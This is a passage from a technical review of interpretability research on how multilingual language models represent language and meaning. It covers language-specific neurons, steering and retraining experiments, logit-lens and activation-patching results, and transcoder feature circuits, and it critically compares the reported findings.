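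Asking the model for the target language scored about 68 on average, less than steering. But it scored just 7.1 for English, which is strange for a model trained to follow instructions and suggests a problem with the prompts. Adding the average difference in activations between two languages to the residual stream scored 84.5, so researchers can steer a model's language without identifying individual neurons.

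If the neurons mainly select a language, amplifying them should make little difference when the model is already using that language. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* tested this in six models by setting each LAPE neuron to its highest sentence-average activation in that language. Average accuracy on three benchmarks changed by −0.8 to +1.3 points, although some languages gained much more. Amplifying a different language's neurons lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 7.2 points on two commonsense benchmarks, but by no more than about one point on factual questions. So amplifying the wrong language's neurons can harm more than the model's choice of words, though some of the loss may come from the model expecting text in another language.

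The paper also reports that amplification shifted models towards the target language more than 90% of the time, but it counts any increase in the relative probability of an answer in that language as a shift. By this measure, even setting the English neurons to zero shifted the models from Indonesian towards English in 84% to 100% of cases.

### Adding and multiplying

*Language Arithmetics* adds a neuron's average value for the target language to its current value, instead of replacing one with the other. It also multiplies the values of the source language's neurons by zero, which is the same as zero ablation:

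- Target-language neuron: new value = current value + average value in the target language
- Source-language neuron: new value = current value × 0

Suppose a Japanese neuron averages 1.5 on Japanese text and has values of 0.2 and 0.8 on two successive tokens. Replacing each value with the average gives 1.5 both times, while adding the average preserves the difference between the tokens, giving 1.7 and 2.3.

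The researchers tested this on six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", translated into 21 languages. They tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer each question in every target language. The table shows how often it used the target language when they selected 5% of neurons. DiffMean adds the difference between the average values for the target language and for the other 20.

| Intervention | Target neurons on | Target neurons on, source neurons off |
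|---|---|---|
| Addition | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Replacement | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| DiffMean | 37.5% | 51.2% |

The paper suggests that addition works best because it disrupts the model less. It may instead work best because it raises the neurons' values more than replacement does. Once the model starts writing Japanese, its Japanese neurons are already near 1.5, and adding another 1.5 takes them to about 3. Comparing addition with replacement at a higher value would help distinguish these explanations.

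*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* also turns on target neurons while suppressing source neurons. It mean-patches the source neurons selected by its own method but zeroes those selected by LAPE, so any difference in steering could come from the replacement value instead of the selection method.

The other four tasks in *Language Arithmetics* were translation, question answering, reading comprehension and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Turning on the neurons of the target language or of related languages usually helped. The gains were modest, at most 10–20% for most language pairs, and were more consistent for translation and question answering than for the other two tasks.

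Hindi and Urdu benefited from almost any language's neurons, and the paper suggests this is because some neurons have several functions. For natural language inference, there may be another explanation. The task has three possible answers, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time, but Llama's starting scores were 29% in Hindi and 13% in Urdu. Many of its replies probably did not contain a valid answer, so an intervention could raise the score just by changing the format of the reply.

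### Fallback languages

In the same paper, researchers asked 70 questions in English and switched off the neurons for one major language after another. With the English neurons off, Llama 3.1 8B answered a few questions in Spanish, French or Russian. With French off too, the answers that changed language were mainly in Russian, with some in Italian, Spanish and Arabic. With Spanish, Italian and Portuguese also off, the model used more Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Once German, Russian and Arabic were off as well, it used Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. Thai and Vietnamese were not among the 21 languages whose neurons the researchers had identified. Some answers were still in English, Spanish and French throughout.

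The paper describes this as an internal fallback mechanism. But no special mechanism may be needed, since suppressing the most likely language makes another one the most likely. The order may also depend on shared neurons. Switching off French removes some neurons that Spanish and Italian use, which would favour Russian even if Spanish would otherwise have been more likely.

Setting the neurons to zero did not produce these fallbacks. The researchers had to set them to −1 in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral Nemo. The paper's description suggests these are values after the activation function. If so, no text could produce them, because SiLU never goes below about −0.28, and the fallback languages might partly reflect how the model behaves in an abnormal state.

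### Can retraining improve a language?

Steering uses abilities a model already has. If language-selective neurons also store knowledge of a language, training only those neurons on more text in that language should improve the model's performance in it.

Zhao and colleagues trained the neurons selected by PLND, about 0.1% of Mistral 7B's parameters, on 400 Wikipedia articles in each language. They report average gains across four tasks of 3.6 percentage points for five high-resource languages and 2.3 points for Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic and Swahili (2.2 in their detailed results). Training the same number of random neurons brought no improvement. Training on 800 articles worked less well than training on 400, which they attribute to overfitting to Wikipedia.

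Average performance in English rose by 3.5 points after training on Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic or Swahili, more than the average gain in those languages. Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence that different neurons serve different languages. It seems more like evidence against this, since training neurons that serve only Swahili should not improve English. PLND's lists can include neurons that other languages also need, so the training may have improved shared components.

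In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) reported a negative result with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. They trained the models on English examples of two tasks, natural language inference (XNLI) and question answering (XQuAD), then tested them in other languages. During the tests, they replaced the values of the target language's neurons with statistics such as their average on Wikipedia text in that language.

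In Llama, setting LAPE neurons to the average changed XNLI accuracy from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese, from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu. In Mistral, it lowered Hindi accuracy from 76.1% to 69.8%. The effects on XQuAD were larger but inconsistent. The share of Chinese answers in Llama that exactly matched the reference fell from 56% to 10%, but a score that gives credit for partial matches fell only from 77.5 to 62.8, so many answers were still close to correct but worded differently. Another way of selecting neurons raised the share of exact matches to 61% for Chinese in Llama but lowered the share from 39% to 11% for Vietnamese in Mistral.

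Mondal and colleagues also trained the selected neurons with LoRA, a method that adds the product of two small trainable matrices to each large weight matrix. They trained the attention layers at the same time. Whether they selected neurons for English, the target language or both, Llama's XNLI accuracy stayed within half a point of the original result.

They suggest that the tasks also need these neurons, so overwriting their values removes useful information. Le and Li similarly describe the neurons as selective for a language but still part of shared processing. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural FOXP2*, avoid the problem by steering learned features instead of single neurons, and report improvements in Hindi and Spanish.

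Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, got a positive result with much more text. They used LAPE to select neurons for 12 languages, including Maltese, Welsh and Nepali, and trained only those neurons on up to 100 million tokens of each language. In Llama 3.1 8B, they updated between 1,150 neurons (for Georgian) and 6,020 (for Welsh), or 0.2% to 0.9% of the model's parameters. The average score across six tests rose from 29.6 to 33.0.

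### Comparing the training experiments

The table shows the average score change in points for the languages tested. Zhao and colleagues' row covers only the four languages with less training data, and Mondal and colleagues' row covers Llama on XNLI with the target language's neurons trained.

| Study | Training text | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 400 articles in the target language | +2.2 | −0.2 |
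| Mondal and colleagues | 100,000 task examples in English | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Up to 100 million tokens in the target language | +3.5 | +0.3 |

The language of the training text is probably the most important difference. Mondal and colleagues wanted to know whether skills learned in English would transfer better, so they gave the models no new Hindi or Urdu text. Hindi neurons are unlikely to learn much from English, because training changes a neuron's output vector in proportion to the neuron's value, and most neurons that LAPE selects for Hindi have values close to zero on English text. Mondal and colleagues' learning rate for XNLI, which controls the size of each update, was also a hundred times lower than that of Gurgurov and colleagues. The neurons may therefore have barely changed.

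Differences between the experiments may also explain the conflicting results of activating neurons without retraining them. Mondal and colleagues had already trained Llama on the task, so it scored 75% on Hindi XNLI, compared with 29% in *Language Arithmetics*. A model that can already do the task has less to gain from having its Hindi neurons activated. Mondal and colleagues may also have set the neurons to the wrong value. Their statistics include many values too low for SiLU to produce, so they apparently recorded them before the activation function. If they then inserted these values after it, the neurons' activations would have been abnormal.

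It is less clear whether a model stores its knowledge of a language in the selected neurons. In Gurgurov and colleagues' experiment, the average translation score was 18.3 before training, 22.4 after training the selected neurons and 22.1 after training the same number of random ones. Training almost any neurons could apparently improve translation. The choice of neurons mattered more for reading comprehension and topic classification, where the average rose from 53.7 to 55.9 with the selected neurons but fell to 46.9 with random ones. On general tests in English, the model scored 63.1 before training, 63.0 after training the selected neurons and 58.8 after training random ones.

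The main advantage of the selected neurons therefore seems to be that researchers can change them without damaging the model's other abilities. Comparisons with other training methods are less reliable. After all its weights were trained, the model scored 21% on a reading test with four options. This is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the training probably went wrong.

Training the neurons selected for responding to particular languages changed their output vectors more than the weights that determine their activations, by a factor of three to five in the later layers. The model's internal vectors for translations of the same sentence were also more similar after this training than after training random neurons, with an average cosine similarity of 0.905 compared with 0.877.

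## Meaning and language identity in the middle layers

The evidence for shared meaning comes from the residual stream, where the vectors for a sentence and its translation are most similar in the middle layers. Tang and colleagues also found the fewest language-specific neurons in these layers of Llama 2. But researchers can identify a text's language almost perfectly from the same vectors, so it may be wrong to call the middle layers "language-neutral".

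### Similarity between translations

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) measured it between English and other languages. The average rose through the early layers, peaked at about 0.7 to 0.8 and fell near the output. The peak was around layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B but layer 22 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, so "middle" is a loose description.

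A high cosine similarity does not show that a model represents two sentences as having the same meaning. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) found that Finnish sentences followed the same curve when paired with random English sentences. One likely reason is that all the vectors in a layer share a large component, which raises the similarity of every pair.

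Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the average similarity of unrelated sentences. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this for 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations, comparing the vectors at each sentence's last token. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Baichuan 2 (a mostly Chinese model) and BLOOM, which has no dominant language. Translations had more similar vectors than unrelated sentences did, and the gap was widest in the middle layers, even in BLOOM. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* found the same pattern with other languages and models.

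The dip near the output seems more consistent than the one near the input. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) studied models that send each token to only a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and compared expert activity on Hebrew and English. Similarity was lowest in the last layers of every model, but only the Qwen models also had low similarity in the first layers. Language-specific neurons are also concentrated near the output more consistently than near the input.

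In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the rise and fall. They built pairs of artificial languages from rules arranged in levels. The languages in a pair share the upper rules, which stand for meaning, but have different lower rules, which turn the meaning into tokens. The best way to predict the next token is to work up from the tokens seen so far to the shared levels, then back down to the tokens of one language. Small transformers trained on these languages had the same similarity profile as real models. The two languages' vectors never became identical, because the model still needs lower-level information to produce the next token.

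This explanation implies that the residual stream carries language-specific information from earlier layers through the middle layers, alongside newly computed meaning. Doshi and colleagues tested this in Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B by subtracting the part of each layer's vectors that could be predicted linearly from the previous layer. In most layers, the remainder was more similar across languages than the full vectors were.

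### English words in the middle layers

Researchers can also find which word a middle-layer vector is closest to by multiplying the vector by the unembedding matrix, as if it had come from the last layer. This method, called the logit lens, gives a probability for every token at every layer.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2. One of their prompts gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" ("flower"). They chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could compare the two probabilities directly. In the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers, the lens gave nearly uniform probabilities across the vocabulary. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more likely than the Chinese one, although the task involved no English.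 The Chinese word became more likely in the last ten layers.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with ordinary text. They gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. Between layers 17 and 31, the English translation of the next token was more likely than the Chinese token. Baichuan 2 favoured Chinese in its middle layers while it processed English. In BLOOM, no language clearly dominated, and the most likely tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites earlier work in which two models trained mainly on Japanese defaulted to Japanese. The language the lens reveals therefore seems to depend on the training data.

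Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) measured how common these English readouts are in longer text in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. They had four models generate 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in an earlier layer. The Chinese results are the clearest, because some French, German and Dutch words are spelled the same as in English. For Chinese, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B.

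Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, more than the other three models, which may explain its low figure. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models might also rely more on English, but Aya is half the size of the Llama model and relies on it less. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but articles and prepositions seldom did in Llama and Aya.

### Moving a concept between prompts

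The logit lens shows what researchers can read from a vector, but the model might not use that information. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to test whether it does. This method copies a vector from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes.

They gave Llama 2 7B two translation prompts. The source prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the target prompt asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the vector at the source prompt's last token into the same place in the target run, one layer at a time. The answer depended on the layer:

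| Layer of the copied vector | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Copying a vector from layers 12–16 changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The representation at the last token apparently encoded Italian as the output language before it encoded the concept of a book.

The researchers then changed the concept while keeping the language the same. They copied the vectors at the last token of the German word for "book" over those of the French word for "lemon", in one layer and all later ones. When they started at any layer up to the 15th, the model usually answered "book" in Chinese. The layers that produce Chinese could evidently use a concept that came from a German word.

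This result has two possible explanations. The model might represent the concept separately from the language, or it might represent a German version of the concept and have a way to translate German into Chinese. To distinguish between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for one concept from five prompts with different input and output languages. If each vector is the sum of a shared meaning and a language part, averaging leaves the meaning intact:

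average of (meaning + languageᵢ) = meaning + average of languageᵢ

Averaging across languages raised the probability of the right answer. If concept and language were entangled, the average should have been a confusing mixture. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not raise the probability, so the improvement came from combining languages. The researchers found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

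The five input languages included Chinese, the language of the answer, so part of the improvement could come from the Chinese word itself. In a further experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers inserted averaged vectors from prompts with no English words into a prompt that asked for a definition in English. The model's definitions were about as good as, or better than, those it gave when asked directly.

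The words were simple, mostly names of things one can picture. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### Translation into English or shared concepts?

Schut and colleagues conclude that models make important decisions in a representation close to English and then translate them. Zhao and colleagues similarly hypothesise that models convert questions into English before solving them. Wendler and colleagues argue instead that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words because English dominated the training. Dumas and colleagues also favour the view that languages share concepts.

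The logit lens cannot settle this, because it only detects the part of a vector that lines up with output tokens. Wendler and colleagues measured how large this part is, on a scale where a typical output token's vector scores 100%. The vectors in Llama 2's middle layers scored about 20%, rising to 30% at the end, so the lens misses most of what they contain. A vector for the concept of a flower could be slightly closer to "flower" than to its Chinese equivalent even if the model has not selected an English word.

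Schut and colleagues also have evidence from steering, in which they added vectors for topics such as animals to make models write about those topics. Vectors calculated from English sentences usually worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. The researchers argue that if the models used a universal representation, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

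However, English vectors might work better because these models are best at English, so English sentences give a more accurate estimate of the shared concept. The advantage is also inconsistent. Wu and colleagues used the difference between Llama 3's vectors for "good" and "bad" to steer its Spanish and Chinese output towards positive or negative sentiment. The English words worked about as well as their Spanish or Chinese equivalents.

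Patching also can't show whether the shared representations are English-like or language-neutral. If a model mapped a word and its translations to the same English-like vector, averaging across languages would work just as well as it would with neutral concepts.

The best evidence against a literal translation into English comes from other models. BLOOM represents translations similarly without a dominant language, and Baichuan 2 does so while leaning towards Chinese, so a shared representation does not require English. Under both accounts, models trained mostly on English have a shared representation that lies close to English. But a model that translated into English would tend to lose distinctions that English lacks, such as French "tu" and "vous", in its middle layers, whereas one that used shared concepts could keep them. These experiments did not test such distinctions.

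### Language identity at every layer

*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea that middle layers are language-neutral. Martins and Dunn found language-specific features throughout the model they studied, the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B. They used 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament in Portuguese, Spanish and French, with each sentence having the same meaning in all three languages. They averaged each sentence's vectors over its tokens, standardised the results within each layer, and then averaged all the sentences in each language to find that language's centre. If a layer's vectors did not encode language, a Spanish sentence would be about equally far from all three centres.

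Instead, almost every sentence was closest to the centre of its own language, as measured by cosine:

| Layer | Portuguese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| 16 | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The lowest figure in any layer was 96.5%, for Spanish in layer 2. With translated TED talks, every figure was at least 92%, and the lowest were again in the early layers. Martins and Dunn conclude that, in every layer, language organises the vectors more than content does.

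Martins and Dunn then tested 70 strings that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). Native speakers of both languages confirmed that the strings were ambiguous. In layer 1, 85% were closest to the Portuguese centre, but by layer 11, 99% were closest to the Spanish centre. They see this as a preference for Spanish that begins in layer 4.

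The results are less consistent layer by layer. In layer 8, 77% of the ambiguous strings were closest to Portuguese. In layer 15, all of them were closest to French, although they cannot be read as French. So were all the strings that the researchers had made clearly Portuguese or Spanish by adding a sentence. The centres came from parliamentary speeches and the strings from news reports, so in the last layers the distances probably reflect the kind of text as well as the language. This makes the preference for Spanish uncertain.

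A third experiment compared the same strings with and without a preceding sentence in clear Portuguese, Spanish or French. The researchers averaged the vectors of only the original string's tokens, so the words they measured were identical in both cases. The averages still moved towards the language of the added sentence, and they moved more in the middle layers than in the first and last. The middle layers therefore contain information about language that comes from context, not just from the spelling of each word.

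Finally, Martins and Dunn trained a linear classifier on each layer to distinguish about 200 languages, with 5,000 sentences per language. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a language's sentences that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions for that language that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The average across languages was 0.91 in layer 1 and never fell below 0.88 in any layer. Thai, the only language in the collection written in its script, scored at least 0.99 in every layer. Hindi scored lower, between 0.74 and 0.77, because the classifier confused it with other languages written in the same script.

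These results show that the middle layers retain at least some information about language identity. Martins and Dunn accept that the same layers could also contain language-independent concepts.

### Meaning plus a language offset

A model can represent meaning identically in two languages and still make it easy to tell them apart. Suppose each vector has just two entries, one for meaning and one for language:

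| Sentence | Meaning part | Language offset | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat is sleeping | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Le chat dort | (3, 0) | (0, −1) | (3, −1) |
| The dog is sleeping | (−3, 0) | (0, 1) | (−3, 1) |
| Le chien dort | (−3, 0) | (0, −1) | (−3, −1) |

The English centre is (0, 1) and the French centre is (0, −1). "Le chat dort" has a cosine of 0.32 with the French centre and −0.32 with the English one. Each of the four sentences is closest to its own language's centre, so a test like Martins and Dunn's would give 100% accuracy.

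The meaning is still fully shared. "Le chat dort" is 2 units from its English translation, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, but 6 units from "Le chien dort". A classifier trained on English sentences to recognise cats by a positive first entry would work in French without further training.

The example also shows that the percentages do not measure how much of a vector depends on language. The offset here accounts for a tenth of each vector's squared length. If it shrank from 1 to 0.1, every sentence would still be closest to its own language's centre. The sentences in the two languages have the same meanings, so the meaning parts have the same average in both languages and only the offsets separate the centres. Comparing sentences with centres also does not test whether a sentence is closer to others in its language than to its own translation, although Martins and Dunn describe their measure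 this way. In the example, the translation is closer. The results therefore do not support their claim that language matters more than content.

Conversely, similarity can fall even when languages share just as much meaning. If the offset in the example grew from 1 to 3, the cosine between translations would fall from 0.8 to 0, although their meaning parts would still be identical. A growing offset could explain at least some of the drop in similarity near the output, where the model has to choose words in one language.

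The idea of separating meaning from an offset predates this dispute. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) studied 88 languages in XLM-R, an encoder. For each language, they calculated the average vector and the directions in which its vectors varied most. When they kept only the part of one language's vectors that fitted another language's average and directions, predictions became much worse. In the middle layers, the damage was far smaller if they used the other language's directions but kept the first language's own average. In layers 6 to 11, the average difference between two languages' directions and amounts of variation was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees. Languages in those layers differed mostly in their averages.

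*ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) defines the offset in the same spirit for models that write text. In each layer, it is a language's average vector minus the average over all languages:

offset of French = average French vector − average over all languages

Schut and colleagues, who argue for English-centred processing, also found this separation between facts and language. They combined a model's vector for "the capital of Canada" in English with its vector for the same phrase in another language, varying the proportions. Accuracy stayed between the levels for each language alone. The proportions mainly affected which language the model answered in, and the answers generally tended towards English.

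### Where the example is too simple

The vectors of two translations differ by more than a constant offset. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using maths problems in 11 languages. The offsets of 11 languages fit in at most ten dimensions, so the researchers estimated those ten dimensions from one set of problems. They then calculated what share of the squared difference between translations' vectors lay in these dimensions. The share was lowest in the middle layers, at 41% to 59% for new problems from the same source and 24% to 45% for a different set. The rest may come from differences in wording and tokens, or from meanings that the model represents differently in each language.

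Removing the ten dimensions made a classifier trained beforehand much worse at identifying the language in three of the models, with accuracy as low as 24%. But a new classifier trained after the removal was right at least 99.7% of the time, so the languages' average vectors probably still differed in other directions on the second set of problems. A language's offset therefore seems to depend partly on the kind of text.

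The example also assumes that both languages use the same entry for meaning. Doshi and colleagues point out that representations can be similar without this, since two languages' sentences might form the same pattern, with the same neighbours, but in different directions. They found such similarity even between two models trained separately, each on one artificial language. A classifier trained on one language worked on the other only if a single model had been trained on enough sentences that mixed the two. The amount of training data the model needed was inversely proportional to the share of mixed sentences.

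Studies that only compare neighbours therefore cannot show that meaning is shared in the sense of the example. Patching is better evidence, because the layers producing Chinese could not use a German word's vector if the two languages used different directions for the same concept. The transfer from Urdu to Hindi that Pires and colleagues found in multilingual BERT is better evidence for the same reason.

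### Whether the model uses the offset

Changing the offset is a better test of whether later layers rely on language identity, because being able to identify the language in every layer does not show that they use it. Chang and colleagues shifted XLM-R's vectors from one language's average to another's and removed variation that did not fit the second language. The share of predicted tokens in the second language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, while the first language's share fell from 75% to 21%. Adding the average difference between languages had a similar effect on Llama 3.1 in *CLaS-Bench*.

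These results show that the offset can influence the output language, but not that it is necessary. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a vector along the main language direction could change the output language, but removing that direction did not completely suppress the original language, particularly for Spanish. Other directions apparently carry the same information, as Punglia and colleagues' second classifier also suggests.

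Punglia and colleagues then tested whether the language part interferes with reasoning. In Qwen2.5 7B, they weakened it in the middle layers and strengthened it in the upper ones while the model read each problem. With one version of this change, accuracy on maths problems rose from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and fewer answers were both correct and in the right language. The shift in answer language confirms that these directions affect the choice of language, but the researchers changed both sets of layers at once, so it is unclear how much the change in the middle layers contributed.

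Martins and Dunn also tested only one small model, so their results may not be typical. Averaging over tokens may make the language easier to identify, because each token's vector retains information about the word itself. But Punglia and colleagues identified the language perfectly in much larger models using only the last token. In one of these models, that token was a marker that is the same in every language, so the information must have come from earlier in the text. Language can therefore be easy to identify in larger models and without averaging, at least among 11 languages. The relative size of the language and meaning parts may still change as models grow. Researchers could test this by measuring how much each part contributes to the variation in each layer, using the same sentences in models of several sizes.

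## Features and circuits that convert between language and meaning

In the middle layers, a model's vectors encode both the meaning of a sentence and the language it is written in. The model has to combine the two to write the next word. Several research groups have traced parts of this process, and most describe it in terms of units called features instead of neurons.

### Why a single neuron may be the wrong unit

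Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, summarise, is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons. Suppose there are only two neurons for three properties of a text:

| Property | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 1 |
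| Legal | 1 | 0 |
| Poetic | 0 | 1 |

Neither neuron indicates French by itself, but both being active together does, unless the text is both legal and poetic. Superposition therefore works best when few properties occur together. It also makes ablation harder to interpret, because switching off neuron 1 to remove French would also impair the model's processing of legal text.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the mixed properties. It converts a vector x from the model into a much longer list of feature values f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

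f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature has its own direction, a column of W₂, and the rebuilt vector x̂ is a sum of the active features' directions plus a constant. Training favours rebuilding the vector accurately with few active features. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

An autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, whereas a transcoder describes a computation by predicting a feed-forward block's output from its input. Each transcoder in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) has 163,840 features. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the feed-forward block at that layer and every later layer.

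They use these features in place of neurons to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the scores of possible next tokens. They hold the attention weights fixed, so the contributions to a feature add together. They then remove the least influential features and group similar ones by hand.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

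Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese. The French version is "Le contraire de 'petit' est" followed by an opening quotation mark, and the right answer is "grand" ("large"). The graph suggests roughly these steps:

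1. The model reassembles "contraire" from several tokens, which activates features for opposites that also respond to other languages. "Petit" activates features for small size.
2. The opening quotation mark in a French context, along with other cues, activates features for French.
3. At the last token, antonym features in the middle layers help to turn smallness into largeness.
4. Features for largeness and for French together raise the score of "grand".

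The researchers then replaced one group of features at a time in the original model:

| Features replaced | Features inserted | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Synonym, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Small size | Heat, from an English prompt | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| The prompt's language | Another language | An antonym of "small" in the other language |

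The first two replacements are good evidence that the model shares features across languages, because features taken from English prompts also worked in French and Chinese. These replacements add to the patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues, which separated a concept from its language but did not change the operation the model performed on it.

However, the synonym features had to be six times as active as they were on the English prompt. The answer changed at about four times their normal activity in all three languages, which suggests a similar mechanism in each. But the features would not normally be this active, so the experiment may overstate how easily they control the answer.

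The three circuits also differ more than they appear to in a simple diagram. Of the 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to stay in all three simplified graphs.

In this circuit, the shared features for largeness often raise the scores of "large" and "big" directly, whereas answers in other languages depend more on features for producing a word in a particular language. One feature promotes words for "large" in Romance languages and suppresses the English words. English quotation-mark features inhibit this feature, so the English words are suppressed less when the text is in English.

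The Romance-language feature may resemble the "English" neurons in Llama 3.1 that have negative average values on English text, if those neurons signal that a text is not in English.

### What the circuit leaves out

The method only partly captures the crucial step from smallness to largeness. The antonym features seem to work by changing which earlier tokens the attention heads draw on, but the method takes the attention weights from the original model without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of counterexample that exposes a weakness in their approach.

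The transcoder also misses some of what the feed-forward blocks do. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for the largest transcoder trained on Haiku. Their graphs represent the missing part as "error nodes", which affect later features but have no interpretation. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) notes that autoencoders have a similar limit, because changing their features cannot affect the part of a vector that they fail to reconstruct.

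Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well a transcoder could replace the feed-forward blocks of a smaller, 18-layer model. The test was demanding because it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of them. Simplifying a graph usually removes about 90% of its nodes and reduces the behaviour it explains by a further 20%.

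Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successful cases. These results describe the method overall, not the antonym circuit itself, so they give only a rough idea of how much that circuit leaves unexplained.

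A cross-layer transcoder can also make a gradual process look like a single step. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer on a prompt about capital cities, they found a path of length seven made up only of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole path with features in the first layer. If a model converts French into shared meaning over many layers, the antonym graph could show the conversion as a single step. The three replacements are more reliable evidence than the graph because the researchers measured their effects on Haiku's answers.

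### How widely models share features

Lindsey and colleagues also measured how many features languages share, using paragraphs on many subjects and their French and Chinese translations. For each layer and pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in either. If 100 features are active on the English paragraph, 80 on the French one and 60 on both, the overlap is 60/120, or 50%. They compared the overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

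The overlap in features between languages was high in the middle layers and low in the early and late layers. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for two pairs of languages that do not share an alphabet, English and Chinese, and French and Chinese.

This is the opposite of what we might expect if, as Stańczak and colleagues conjecture, limited capacity forces smaller models to share more neurons. However, the comparison covers only two models. Each needs its own transcoder, and differences between the transcoders could affect how many features appear to be shared.

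Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models so they could control the mix of languages in the training text. Their four main models each had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up 20% to 90% of that text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese shared the rest equally. They scored each transcoder feature by the entropy of its activity across the five languages, much as LAPE does for neurons, and gave more weight to features that were active more often.

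In all four models, features were more multilingual in the middle layers than at either end. A fifth model, trained on equal amounts of the four languages other than English, had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. This pattern therefore does not require English or any other dominant language in the training data.

Harrasse and colleagues call the shared representation in the middle layers a fundamental architectural property. But the pattern was absent from their four-layer models, and they attribute this to the models having too few layers. Those models were also trained on simple children's stories instead of web text, so depth may not be the only reason.

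As English's share of the training text grew, the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84%. The overlap among the other languages' features was 89%.

In the late layers, Harrasse and colleagues found a few features for each language that were active on 50% to 100% of its tokens. The model could compute these features largely from information in the early layers and the token embeddings, which suggests that the residual stream carries language identity past the shared middle layers. Replacing one language's late features with another's made words in the second language much more likely, but producing exactly the right word usually required further changes. Languages that dominated training had fewer of these features, just as LAPE finds few neurons for English.

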